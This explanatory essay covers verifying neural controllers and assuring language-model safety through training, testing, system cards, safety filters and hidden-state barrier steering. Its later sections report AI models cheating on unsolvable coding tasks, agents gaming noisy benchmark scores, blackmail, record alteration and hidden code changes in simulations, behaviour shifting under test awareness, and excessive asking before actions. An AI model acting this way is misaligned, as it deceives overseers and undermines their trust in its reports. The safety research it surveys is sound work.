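### The hole around the equilibrium

Chang, Roohi and Gao's *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) introduced the loop for learning a controller and a neural Lyapunov function together. One of their systems was a vehicle following a path, whose state consists of its distance from the path and its error in heading. Their verifier was an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. They gave it a formula that is true exactly where a Lyapunov condition fails. If no state in the region satisfies the formula, the conditions hold throughout the region.

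Close enough to the equilibrium, V and V̇ are smaller than the solver's numerical tolerance, however small it is. Chang and colleagues therefore left out a small ball around the equilibrium, and most later work does the same.

A system can fail to converge to zero inside such a ball. Take ẋ = 0.0001x − x³ and V = x²/2. Then V̇ = x²(0.0001 − x²), which is negative when |x| is above 0.01 and positive closer to zero. A verifier that ignores |x| < 0.02 would accept V, but any nonzero state settles at 0.01 or −0.01 instead of zero. The system therefore isn't asymptotically stable, though an engineer may not care about an error of this size.

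Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, argue that omitting the ball can lead to false certificates and to controllers that fail to stabilise the system. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, who leave out a ball themselves, say that doing so can still give practical guarantees under some further conditions, though not asymptotic stability.

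According to Yarbrough and colleagues, the hole has a radius of about 0.01 in LyZNet and 0.0001 in Fossil, two tools that use an SMT solver, and 0.000001 in Hyperlyve. Hyperlyve can go closer to the equilibrium because V has a constant slope in each region, so the program has to bound only the dynamics.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, cover the hole with a second proof. They use an SMT solver for the region outside the ball and analyse the system's linear approximation inside it. For the cubic system, a similar second proof covers exactly the hole that the grid left. When |x| < 0.075, the term x³ is at most 0.0056 times |x|, so V̇ is at most −0.994x². Together with the grid result, this proves that every start between −0.9 and 0.9 converges to zero.

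### Fewer conditions to check

*Lyapunov-stable Neural-network Control* (Dai et al., 2021) replaces the SMT solver with a mixed-integer solver. It works in discrete time and uses neural networks for the dynamics, the controller and V. Once the solver fixes which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, the whole network is linear and the problem is easy. Thirty neurons have about a billion on/off combinations, but the solver can rule out large groups of them at once.

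Ledesma Martin and Pauli build on this method and give the solver less to prove by choosing a V that is positive by construction. In their most successful design,

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network that never shrinks the distance between two states by more than a factor μ and never stretches it by more than a factor ν. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, V always lies between 0.125‖x‖² and 2‖x‖². Only the decrease condition is then left to verify.

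A mistake in the formula would undermine this saving. Lu and colleagues also use a V that they describe as positive by design. It adds k·log(1 + s²) to a squared network term, where s is the sum of the state's deviations from the equilibrium. But s is zero whenever the deviations cancel, for instance when they are 1 and −1. If the network term is also zero there, V is zero too, so the formula as printed doesn't guarantee that V is positive.

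Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested their method on an inverted pendulum and a path-following vehicle, both with two states. The controllers had only 177 parameters. Training a controller and V together from random values often fails, so they first trained the controller to imitate a standard linear one. After the solver had certified the training region, it checked successive rings further out without retraining. The table shows the average certified area over five runs, in the units of each system's two states, for the design above and for a simple quadratic V.

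| System and stage | Network V | Quadratic V |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, training region | 132 | 60 |
| Pendulum, after expansion | 821 | 324 |
| Vehicle, training region | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Vehicle, after expansion | 24.2 | 55.8 |

Using a network for V instead of a quadratic more than doubled the certified area for the pendulum. For the vehicle, the network gained little in the training region, and the quadratic did better outside it. More freedom in the shape of V therefore doesn't always lead to a larger certified area. In a separate test with one run per setting, reducing the limit ν from 2 to 1 increased the pendulum's expanded area from 558 to 1,511. The tighter limit makes the level sets of V rounder, so a larger one can fit inside the square region that the solver has verified.

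The complete procedure took between 73 and 359 seconds on average, depending on the system and the type of V. With one of the six types, the procedure failed to certify the pendulum's training region within the 15-minute limit in one of five runs. Such a failure does not show whether the controller is stable.

### Bounds and splitting

A third kind of verifier computes bounds on a function instead of solving for exact values. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies one such verifier, α,β-CROWN, to Lyapunov conditions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

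The task is to prove that some function F is positive for every input in a box. Take

F(x) = 0.1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x), for x between −1 and 1.

This equals 0.1 when x is negative and 0.1 + x when x is positive, so the property is true. The simplest way to bound F is to track ranges. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(2x) between 0 and 2, so F is at least 0.1 − 1 + 0 = −0.9. This bound is far too low because it assumes the first neuron can be at its highest value while the second is at its lowest, although both depend on the same x.

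Bound propagation keeps track of this dependence by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z can lie anywhere between ℓ and u, with ℓ negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

for any α between 0 and 1. F subtracts the first neuron, so a lower bound on F needs its upper line, (x + 1)/2. F adds the second neuron, so the bound needs its lower line, which is x/2 if α is 1/4. The result is

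F(x) ≥ 0.1 − (x + 1)/2 + x/2 = −0.4.

The terms in x cancel, and the bound has improved from −0.9 to −0.4. But it is still negative, so it proves nothing yet.

The program now splits the box at zero. For negative x both neurons are off, and for positive x both are on, so the lines match the neurons exactly. The bound is 0.1 on each half, which completes the proof. Splitting a box wherever the bound is inconclusive is called branch and bound.

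In a deep network, the program starts at the output and replaces the last layer of neurons with lines. This gives a bound in terms of the previous layer, and the program repeats the step until the bound depends only on the network's input. It can find the range of each neuron's input by running the same procedure on the earlier part of the network. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

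The same method works for sines, products and other operations, so the program can treat the controller, the dynamics and V as one large function. The α in the program's name refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which it adjusts to improve the bound. The β refers to splitting the problem into cases by whether a neuron is on or off, instead of cutting the box.

Li and colleagues recommend searching for a counterexample first, because a single one disproves the property being checked. If the search fails, the program tries one pass of bound propagation, then starts splitting boxes along their longest side or the side where the bound varies most. If time runs out, it reports the result as unknown.

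This procedure needs a box as its input, while a proof of stability concerns a set on which V is below some level. Checking the decrease condition on a whole box can easily fail even if V is a valid certificate for part of it. In the cubic example, V rises beyond |x| = 1, so a check of the box from −1.5 to 1.5 would fail. Yang and colleagues therefore use a condition that excuses the states where V is high. For a system in discrete time, every state x in the box must satisfy one of two requirements:

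- V(x) is at least ρ; or
- the next state is also in the box, and V there is at most (1 − κ)V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1.

A trajectory that starts in the box with V below ρ must satisfy the second requirement, so its next state is also in the box with V below ρ. The same reasoning applies at every later step. V is multiplied by at most 1 − κ each time, so it goes to zero. With κ = 0.1, at most about 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps. The condition therefore proves both that the trajectory converges and that it cannot leave the box. In continuous time, Li and colleagues add a check that no trajectory can cross the sides of the box where V is low.

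### How large the certified systems are

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with three other methods for finding and proving a Lyapunov function when the controller is already fixed. One of these, a two-stage method that Li, Zhong, Hu and Zhang published in 2025, uses α,β-CROWN. The table gives average times in seconds for some of the systems in the comparison, with a limit of one hour per run.

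| System | States | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-equation example, ±10 | 2 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 | 8.3 |
| Pendulum with network controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz equations, stable setting | 3 | Timed out | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | Timed out | Timed out | Failed | 3,194 |
| Epidemic in 3 linked groups | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | Not run | 7.0 |
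| Epidemic in 10 linked groups | 10 | Timed out | Not run | Not run | 77 |

The comparison somewhat favours Hyperlyve, because LyZNet and the two-stage method prove a region of attraction, while Hyperlyve checks only that V is positive and decreases inside a box. The methods also used networks of different sizes.

The epidemic model with ten states is easier to certify than its size suggests. Each state is the infected share of one group, so it cannot be negative, and the nonlinear part of the equations only slows the spread. If the linear part is stable, a suitable weighted sum of the infected shares always decreases, so that sum is a Lyapunov function. A network can represent the sum with very few regions. The certificate for ten groups had 107 regions, fewer than the 167 for four groups.

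The robot arm is a better test. Its controller is a network with four layers of 64 neurons, and the certificate covers angles and speeds within π/8 of the equilibrium. Hyperlyve needed 53 minutes on average to find and prove a V with about 3,000 regions. One check of a finished V took only 143 seconds, so most of the time went into failed candidates and training.

A second comparison is fairer because all the tools checked the same V. Neither α,β-CROWN nor Vibecheck, another general verifier, verified the robot arm's V within an hour. Both also timed out on the epidemics with seven to ten groups, which Hyperlyve checked in just over three seconds. Vibecheck was faster on the Lorenz equations, taking 8.4 seconds to Hyperlyve's 11.7. Enumerating the regions seems to help most when a general verifier would have to split the box many times. Checking the conditions remains hard in general, though.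 Yarbrough and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems.

The same experiment shows that a nearly correct candidate can be mistaken for a correct one. Late in training, one V for the robot arm violated the conditions in a single region. Hyperlyve found the violation in 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck did not find it within an hour. Random tests could easily have missed it too. Early in training, by contrast, a V for the Lorenz equations had violations in 221 regions, and all three tools found one within about two seconds.

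### Training for the verifier

Counterexamples help the learner fix violations, but they don't necessarily make the network's conditions easy to prove. For example, F(x) = c − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x) with c = 0.1 is positive at every sample, so a loss based on samples has nothing left to correct. But the lower bound from a single pass is −0.4, so the verifier has to split the box to prove that F is positive.

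Certified training includes the verifier's bound in the loss. Bound propagation consists of differentiable operations, so gradient descent can adjust the network to raise the bound. In the example, it could raise c to just over 0.5, after which a single pass would prove that F is positive. Shi, Li, Hsieh and Zhang applied the idea to Lyapunov conditions in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*.

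In certified training, Li and colleagues train the model on boxes that together cover the whole region, instead of on individual states. For each box, the program computes a lower bound on how well the condition holds and adds a penalty if the bound is negative. If training cannot raise the bound enough, the program splits the box in two and continues with the halves. It can also add a penalty for ordinary counterexamples. For a drone that flies in a vertical plane, certified training produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained with counterexamples alone.

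Certified training gives up some of the freedom that makes it attractive to train first. F was already positive, so raising c changes it only to make that easier to prove. In a controller, a similar change could reduce performance. Unlike Manek and Kolter's correction, the method doesn't impose one fixed structure, so the network can adapt in whatever way harms task performance least.

A low loss is also stronger evidence that the condition holds when it is computed from bounds over boxes rather than from samples. If the penalty were zero on every box for one fixed set of parameters, the bounds would show that the condition holds throughout the region. But the parameters change with every training update, so bounds computed for earlier boxes no longer apply to the current network. The engineer still has to freeze the parameters and run the verifier over the whole region, and repeat this after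 any retraining, for instance to let a drone carry a heavier load.

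## The case for shaping behaviour by training and instructions

The certified systems so far follow a few equations, and a program can check a condition such as V̇ < 0. A general assistant, by contrast, is a language model that answers questions and carries out tasks on a computer. Its users want it to be honest and to stay within what they have authorised, but no agreed formula defines either property in terms of tokens.

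People can still recognise the properties in particular cases. If a user asks an assistant to delete the old files in one folder, and it also empties the next folder without asking, it has overstepped. A developer can collect thousands of such cases without defining "authorised", and can write down principles in ordinary words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written such principles in a document called Claude's Constitution. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes one of them, which is that the model should behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

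People who favour training argue that examples, preferences and principles like these can convey what a formula cannot. They also note that training works on the largest models, because fine-tuning uses the same kind of computation that produced those models. They accept weaker assurance than a proof would give, because a proof of some other property would not help a user who needs honesty.

### What each method changes

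In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then usually combine several methods to change which answers it tends to give.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with example answers, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, observe that a model trained for safety tends either to refuse or to comply, so a model with only these two answers is a reasonable simplification. Let s be the score for refusing minus the score for complying. Softmax then gives the probability of complying as

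q = 1/(1 + eˢ).

Training on example refusals reduces the loss −log(1 − q), whose slope with respect to s is −q. Each update therefore raises s by an amount proportional to q, so the updates shrink as complying becomes rarer. With a step size of 1 and a start at q = 1/2, q falls to about one in a thousand after 1,000 updates and one in a million after a million, but it never reaches zero.

A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on examples of refusals also affects its answers to prompts outside the training data. This is why a limited set of examples can be useful. But the effect on an unfamiliar prompt may be weak, and Saglam and Kalogerias stress that the examples are finite while the possible inputs are effectively unlimited.

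Preference optimisation uses comparisons instead of model answers. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. This helps when a good answer is easier to recognise than to write. Most versions also discourage the model from moving far from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength β on such movement, the ideal result is

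new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the score that the preferences imply for an answer. Suppose the original model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, β is 1, and refusing scores 5 points more than complying. The odds of complying fall from 1 in 9 to about 1 in 1,300 when written as a ratio of harmful to safe answers, so the model complies about 0.07% of the time. Only an infinite difference in score would bring this to zero.

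In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or sequences of actions, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. The reward can come from a fixed rule, from a model trained on human preferences, or from another model that applies written principles. The formula above also describes the ideal result here if training uses the same penalty on movement. But the reward can only correct acts that occur during training. An act with a probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 sampled answers.

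A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation, so it changes only the model's input. *Section 4a*, a wiki's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models cheated on coding problems with no legitimate solution. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them without special instructions and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the same kind of instruction reduced the rate only from 45.0% to 37.5%. The effect of an instruction therefore depends on the model, and it disappears if someone removes the instruction.

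Saglam and Kalogerias show how strongly a model's input can affect its answer even when the prompt's words stay the same. A model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers. They adjusted these numbers slightly, choosing the direction with a moderation program that scores text for harm. Across five models with between 1 and 20 billion parameters, this eliminated nearly every answer the program had flagged, typically within two adjustments. The same program also scored the results, so some answers may have improved only by that program's measure.

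### What a clean test record proves

Since none of these methods excludes a harmful act, developers have to measure how often it happens. Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With a failure rate above 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

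Ten thousand clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean trials. For n trials, the bound rises from about 3/n with no failures to about 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two.

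The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 10,000 trials are 100 scenarios, each worded in 100 ways, and the wording never affects the outcome. The tester then has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%, a hundred times higher than it seemed.

It also assumes that the trials come from the same distribution as actual use. If a model always fails in one kind of conversation, which makes up one in every thousand uses, and the tests leave out those conversations, the model can pass any number of tests and still fail a million times in a billion uses. Tests that are too short can mislead in the same way, as with the system that grows by 2% a step and passes every 30-step test.

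Many safety tests deliberately overrepresent dangerous situations. This helps developers find failures, but the failure rate differs from that in ordinary use. A model may also act differently when it recognises a test. According to cheema, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a model's choice in 36% of its audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5.5 and 43% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that, for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large this effect is or whether it makes the model look safer.

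### Estimating rarer failures

The 3/n bound uses only whether each trial passed. A language model also provides the probability of every token it could have written, and testers can use these probabilities to study failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

One way is to sample from a different model. A tester fine-tunes a copy of the original until it gives the harmful answer often, say 10% of the time, and then samples 1,000 answers from the copy. About 100 of them will be harmful. Each harmful answer y counts with the weight

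(probability of y under the original) / (probability of y under the copy),

and the safe answers count as zero. The average over all 1,000 answers is an estimate of how often the original gives a harmful answer to that prompt. The weights exactly compensate for how often the copy produces each answer, so the estimate is right on average if the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can. If the copy very rarely produces some kind of harm, though, the sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

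Testers can also extrapolate across prompts. Suppose they estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each of 10,000 prompts. The probability exceeds one in a million for 100 prompts, one in 100,000 for ten, and one in 10,000 for one. Prompts become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in probability. If this pattern continues, one prompt in ten million has a probability above 10%, and a billion prompts would produce roughly 200 harmful answers.

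That estimate is far below the 300,000 allowed by 10,000 clean trials, but it depends on the pattern continuing, which the 3/n bound does not. If one prompt in a million used a trick that always worked, it would add 1,000 failures per billion uses, and a sample of 10,000 prompts would have a 99% chance of containing none of these. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists methods for rare failures among the work still needed before developers can train against failures they seldom observe.

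### Training against ten known failures

Chen and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that training reduces failures that developers can already measure. They studied ten such failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each failure, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see each other's results. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

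The target models had about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and most of their methods used the target model's own answers as training data. Of the methods against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on those of its own answers that did not give in to the user. Of the methods against power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation.

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the training closed. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only some of them. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 27% but the geometric mean is zero. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores for knowledge,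 mathematics or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then tested the models with Petri, an auditing program that simulates conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length. But training against a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalised.

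In the study's comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed methods. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

Choosing the best of many noisy scores makes a method look better than it is, and some agents tried to exploit this. A monitoring program identified 39 of 1,601 methods as involving cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The study reported none of the 39 as its best method for any failure.

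In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger commercial model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had produced a set of about 2,400 examples that gave the early version an alignment score of 65% in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that a small amount of data can have a large effect on alignment, but the early version had already received some safety-related training, and Sonnet had used Petri scores to choose between its attempts.

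Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also note that developers cannot train against a benchmark for a failure nobody has noticed. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives an example. In earlier tests, some models resorted to blackmail in simulated companies, and Anthropic later reported substantial progress on those tests. In newer simulations, models have failed in other ways, such as altering records and hiding a change to a program's code.

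Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about research that has no clear benchmark. They argue that automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents detect, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then trust a model without good reason. Chen and colleagues avoid much of this problem by choosing failures with existing benchmarks, so their success is weak evidence about the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

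### The evidence for Claude Opus 5.5

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, shows what assurance looks like for a large model whose developer relies on training and tests. Overall, Anthropic judges that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) is "low".

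The main alignment test is an automated audit. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model got the best scores so far on this audit and was much less likely than recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. The audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Even if these were independent samples of ordinary use and the model had passed them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.15%, or 1.5 million failures in a billion uses. The audit is therefore better suited to comparing models than to bounding the failure rate in use, and Anthropic's claims about it are mostly comparisons.

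Other tests gave mixed results. On single requests, Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, it refused malicious requests least often of the models compared, although it also helped with legitimate security tasks most often.

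The audit also revealed weaknesses in the property that the folder example describes. Mowshowitz, in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, quotes the card's description of the model as "accepting unverifiable claims of authorization". The model is also more likely to ask before taking a potentially destructive action, as a cautious developer would want, but Mowshowitz finds that it now asks far too often. Training can also have unintended effects. He reports that Opus 5.5 showed less interest in having a say in its own training, and that Anthropic did not know the cause.

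Anthropic bases its verdict of "low" on several kinds of evidence rather than a single failure rate. Its *Risk Report* (2026), on which the card relies, argues that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". It supports this with four weaker claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the details of the actual training, and the alignment tests. Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all depend on the same mistake. For instance, if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, both the current test results and the experience with earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

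Outside evaluation did not settle the question. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but mainly for whether it could speed up AI research, and did not try to assess its alignment.

### Putting safety into pretraining

Safety fine-tuning usually uses much less data than pretraining and changes the parameters only modestly, so later training for another purpose can weaken the safe behaviour. Some researchers try to make this behaviour more lasting by training for it during pretraining.

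*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers built in this way. Its developers scored web pages for how unsafe they were. They rewrote moderately unsafe pages as safe text with more context, and turned highly unsafe ones into educational articles or into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. The model therefore still learned about dangerous subjects, along with safe ways of responding to them.

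Shang and colleagues compared SafeLM with a model of the same size that had ordinary pretraining. They gave both the same safety fine-tuning, then trained them on school mathematics. After the mathematics training, the ordinary model complied with harmful requests much more often, while SafeLM's compliance changed little. But SafeLM was considerably worse at general tasks, and pretraining every new model this way would be expensive.

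Shang and colleagues therefore tried to transfer SafeLM's behaviour to ordinary models. The ordinary model writes an answer to a safety prompt, SafeLM supplies probabilities for each next token, and training moves the ordinary model's probabilities towards them. Because the ordinary model writes the answers, SafeLM can correct the mistakes that model tends to make. They found that this worked better than training on answers SafeLM wrote.

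After the transfer, mathematics training raised the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 for a model that had only ordinary safety fine-tuning. The model with transferred safety averaged 48.20% on general tasks, compared with 27.42% for SafeLM. The method worked on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading commercial models.

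## The case for enforcing an invariant while the system runs

Developers who rely on training have to estimate how often harmful acts still occur. For some kinds of harm, engineers can avoid needing this estimate by placing a second, much simpler component between the learned component and the outside world. The learned component can propose anything. If the second component maintains an invariant for every possible proposal, the proof that the invariant holds doesn't depend on the learned component, which can be any size and can change with every training run.

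Engineers have long protected machines by enforcing an invariant during operation. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) compares the idea to a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise.

### The barrier condition

A barrier function h is non-negative exactly on the safe set, so the system is safe as long as h doesn't drop below zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the basic test to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s. If the slope of h is nonzero all along the boundary, the safe set is invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every boundary point.

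This test gives a controller no guidance before it reaches the boundary. Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere would also be safe, but then the state could never get closer to the boundary than it already is. Ames and colleagues point out that a Lyapunov function has the same drawback, because every one of its level sets is invariant. They use a weaker condition, which lets h fall but makes it fall more slowly as it gets smaller:

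ḣ ≥ −αh, for some α > 0.

This is enough because the condition keeps the rate of change of e^(αt)·h, which is e^(αt)·(ḣ + αh), from being negative. So h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), and a system that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0. The condition also works with other increasing functions of h in place of αh, but a constant α, as in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), is easier to handle.

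A safety filter applies the condition to a controller's proposals. At each moment it picks the command closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the condition. Take the system ẋ = u, where the command u sets the velocity directly, with the limit x ≤ 1. The barrier function h = 1 − x has ḣ = −u, so the condition becomes

u ≤ α(1 − x).

At x = 0.9 with α = 1, the largest permitted command is 0.1. The filter changes a proposed 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves a proposed 0.05 or −2 unchanged. Suppose the system starts at x = 0 and a badly trained controller always proposes 0.5. The filter does nothing until x = 0.5. From then on it sets u = 1 − x, so x reaches 0.9 about 2.6 units of time after the start and never reaches 1.

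The value of α determines when the filter starts to change the controller's output. With α = 10, the filter would not change the same controller's output until x = 0.95, and would then slow the system much more sharply.

The condition also helps after a disturbance. If a gust pushes x to 1.2, then h = −0.2 and, with α = 1, the filter allows only commands of −0.2 or less, which bring the state back towards the limit. Ames and colleagues prove that, in general, the condition makes the safe set asymptotically stable as well as invariant.

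A computer issues commands at intervals, which can break the guarantee. With α = 10, the filter permits u = 1 at x = 0.9. If the computer holds that command for 0.2 units of time, x reaches 1.1. In discrete time, engineers therefore require the next value of h to be at least (1 − s)h, where s lies between 0 and 1. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats s as adjustable. With s = 1, the filter requires only that the next state is safe, while a small s makes it intervene early.

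### What the filter needs from the machine

In many machines the command enters the equations linearly, so ḣ is linear in the command too. The permitted commands then fill one side of a flat boundary, and the filter can find the nearest permitted command with the same kind of projection that Manek and Kolter apply to a model's velocity.

The command has to affect h, though. For a car with position x and speed v, the command u is the acceleration. If h = 1 − x, then ḣ = −v, which doesn't contain u. The usual remedy is to define a second function

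h₁ = ḣ + αh = −v + α(1 − x)

and filter the command so that ḣ₁ ≥ −h₁. If h₁ starts non-negative it stays so, and h₁ ≥ 0 is just the original barrier condition for h. With α = 1, the filter requires u ≤ 1 − x − 2v. At x = 0.5 and v = 0.3 this means u ≤ −0.1, so the car has to brake gently although it is still half a unit from the limit.

Real brakes have a maximum force. A car travelling at speed 2 with a maximum deceleration of 1 needs 2 units of distance to stop, so from x = 0 it will pass x = 1 whatever the filter does. The engineer has to shrink the safe set to the states from which the brakes can still keep the car within the limit, which here means v²/2 ≤ 1 − x. For complicated machines, finding such a set can be as hard as finding a Lyapunov function.

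A filter may also stop a system from doing its job. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) considers controllers that would bring the system to its goal from every starting state. Adding a filter to such a controller can create new resting points, endless cycles or trajectories that run off to infinity. For example, suppose a robot always heads straight for its goal and a round obstacle lies exactly in between. As the robot nears the obstacle, the filter removes more and more of its forward motion. The proposed command has no sideways part, so the robot stops safely at the obstacle's edge and never reaches its goal.

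### A language model above a control loop

The simplest way to use a filter with a language model is to let the model choose goals for a physical machine. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys such systems and recommends using the model as a slow supervisor. Every few seconds or minutes, the model sets parameters such as a target position. An ordinary controller holds these parameters until the next update and reacts to the machine within milliseconds, while a safety filter checks the commands. If the model asks a vehicle to go faster than is safe, the filter slows the vehicle down. The invariant, that the vehicle stays within a safe speed, holds whatever the model proposes, as long as the model cannot change the filter's limits.

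Proving that the machine also converges is harder. Du and Chan treat a wrong answer from the model as a disturbance of limited size. If the controller limits the effects of such disturbances, the machine ends up near its target, at a distance that depends on how wrong the model can be. They present this as a template for proofs rather than a theorem, since the model's error still has to be bounded. They identify the lack of stability proofs for such systems as the field's central open problem. They also find that guarantees get weaker the more directly the model drives the machine.

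To apply an invariant to an assistant that writes text or uses a computer, researchers have to decide what counts as its state, because it has no position or speed to keep within limits. Some use the numbers inside the model, and others use the actions the model requests.

### Steering hidden states

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it processes. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, a method that monitors the hidden state at layer 20 while the model generates text and is designed to keep that state inside a safe set.

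Nobody has a formula for this set, so Tran and colleagues learn it from examples. They train a small network b to be positive on hidden states from safe answers and negative on those from unsafe ones. The labels apply to whole answers, so every token of an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, even a harmless word.

At each token, the program treats the change from the previous hidden state to the new one as a proposed velocity u. If b is negative at the new state, the program replaces u with the nearest change that satisfies

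∇bᵀu + αb ≥ 0,

using the slope and value of b at the new state.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number and b equals that number. The previous state is 0.2 and the model proposes −0.3, a change of −0.5. With α = 0.01, the setting in the main experiments, the change must be at least 0.003, so the correction cancels the whole move towards the unsafe side and the new state becomes 0.203. If the previous state had been −0.2, the same correction would give −0.197, which is still unsafe, and getting back to zero could take many tokens.

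A developer can train separate barriers for different kinds of harm and merge them into one:

B = −(1/κ)·ln(e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + …).

The sum is at least as large as its largest term, so B is never greater than the smallest barrier. Keeping B non-negative therefore keeps all the barriers non-negative. With κ = 100 and two barriers at 0.03 and 0.05, B is about 0.029. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on different categories of harm. Without steering, a small model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of test prompts. One barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 reduced it to 0.9%.

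Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected change satisfies the barrier condition for B, which makes the set where B ≥ 0 locally invariant. The proof assumes that the hidden state moves by exactly the chosen change. In a real model, the next hidden state also depends on the earlier text and on which token the program samples. They rely on the assumption for only one step at a time, and the program checks the barrier again at the next token.

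The main experiments used four models that had already received safety training. Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on 320 harmful behaviours and tested them on 80 others. The table shows percentages without and with BarrierSteer. The first two columns of results give the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer, first for nine standard methods and then for an adaptive method that optimises against the defended model.

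| Model | Standard attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
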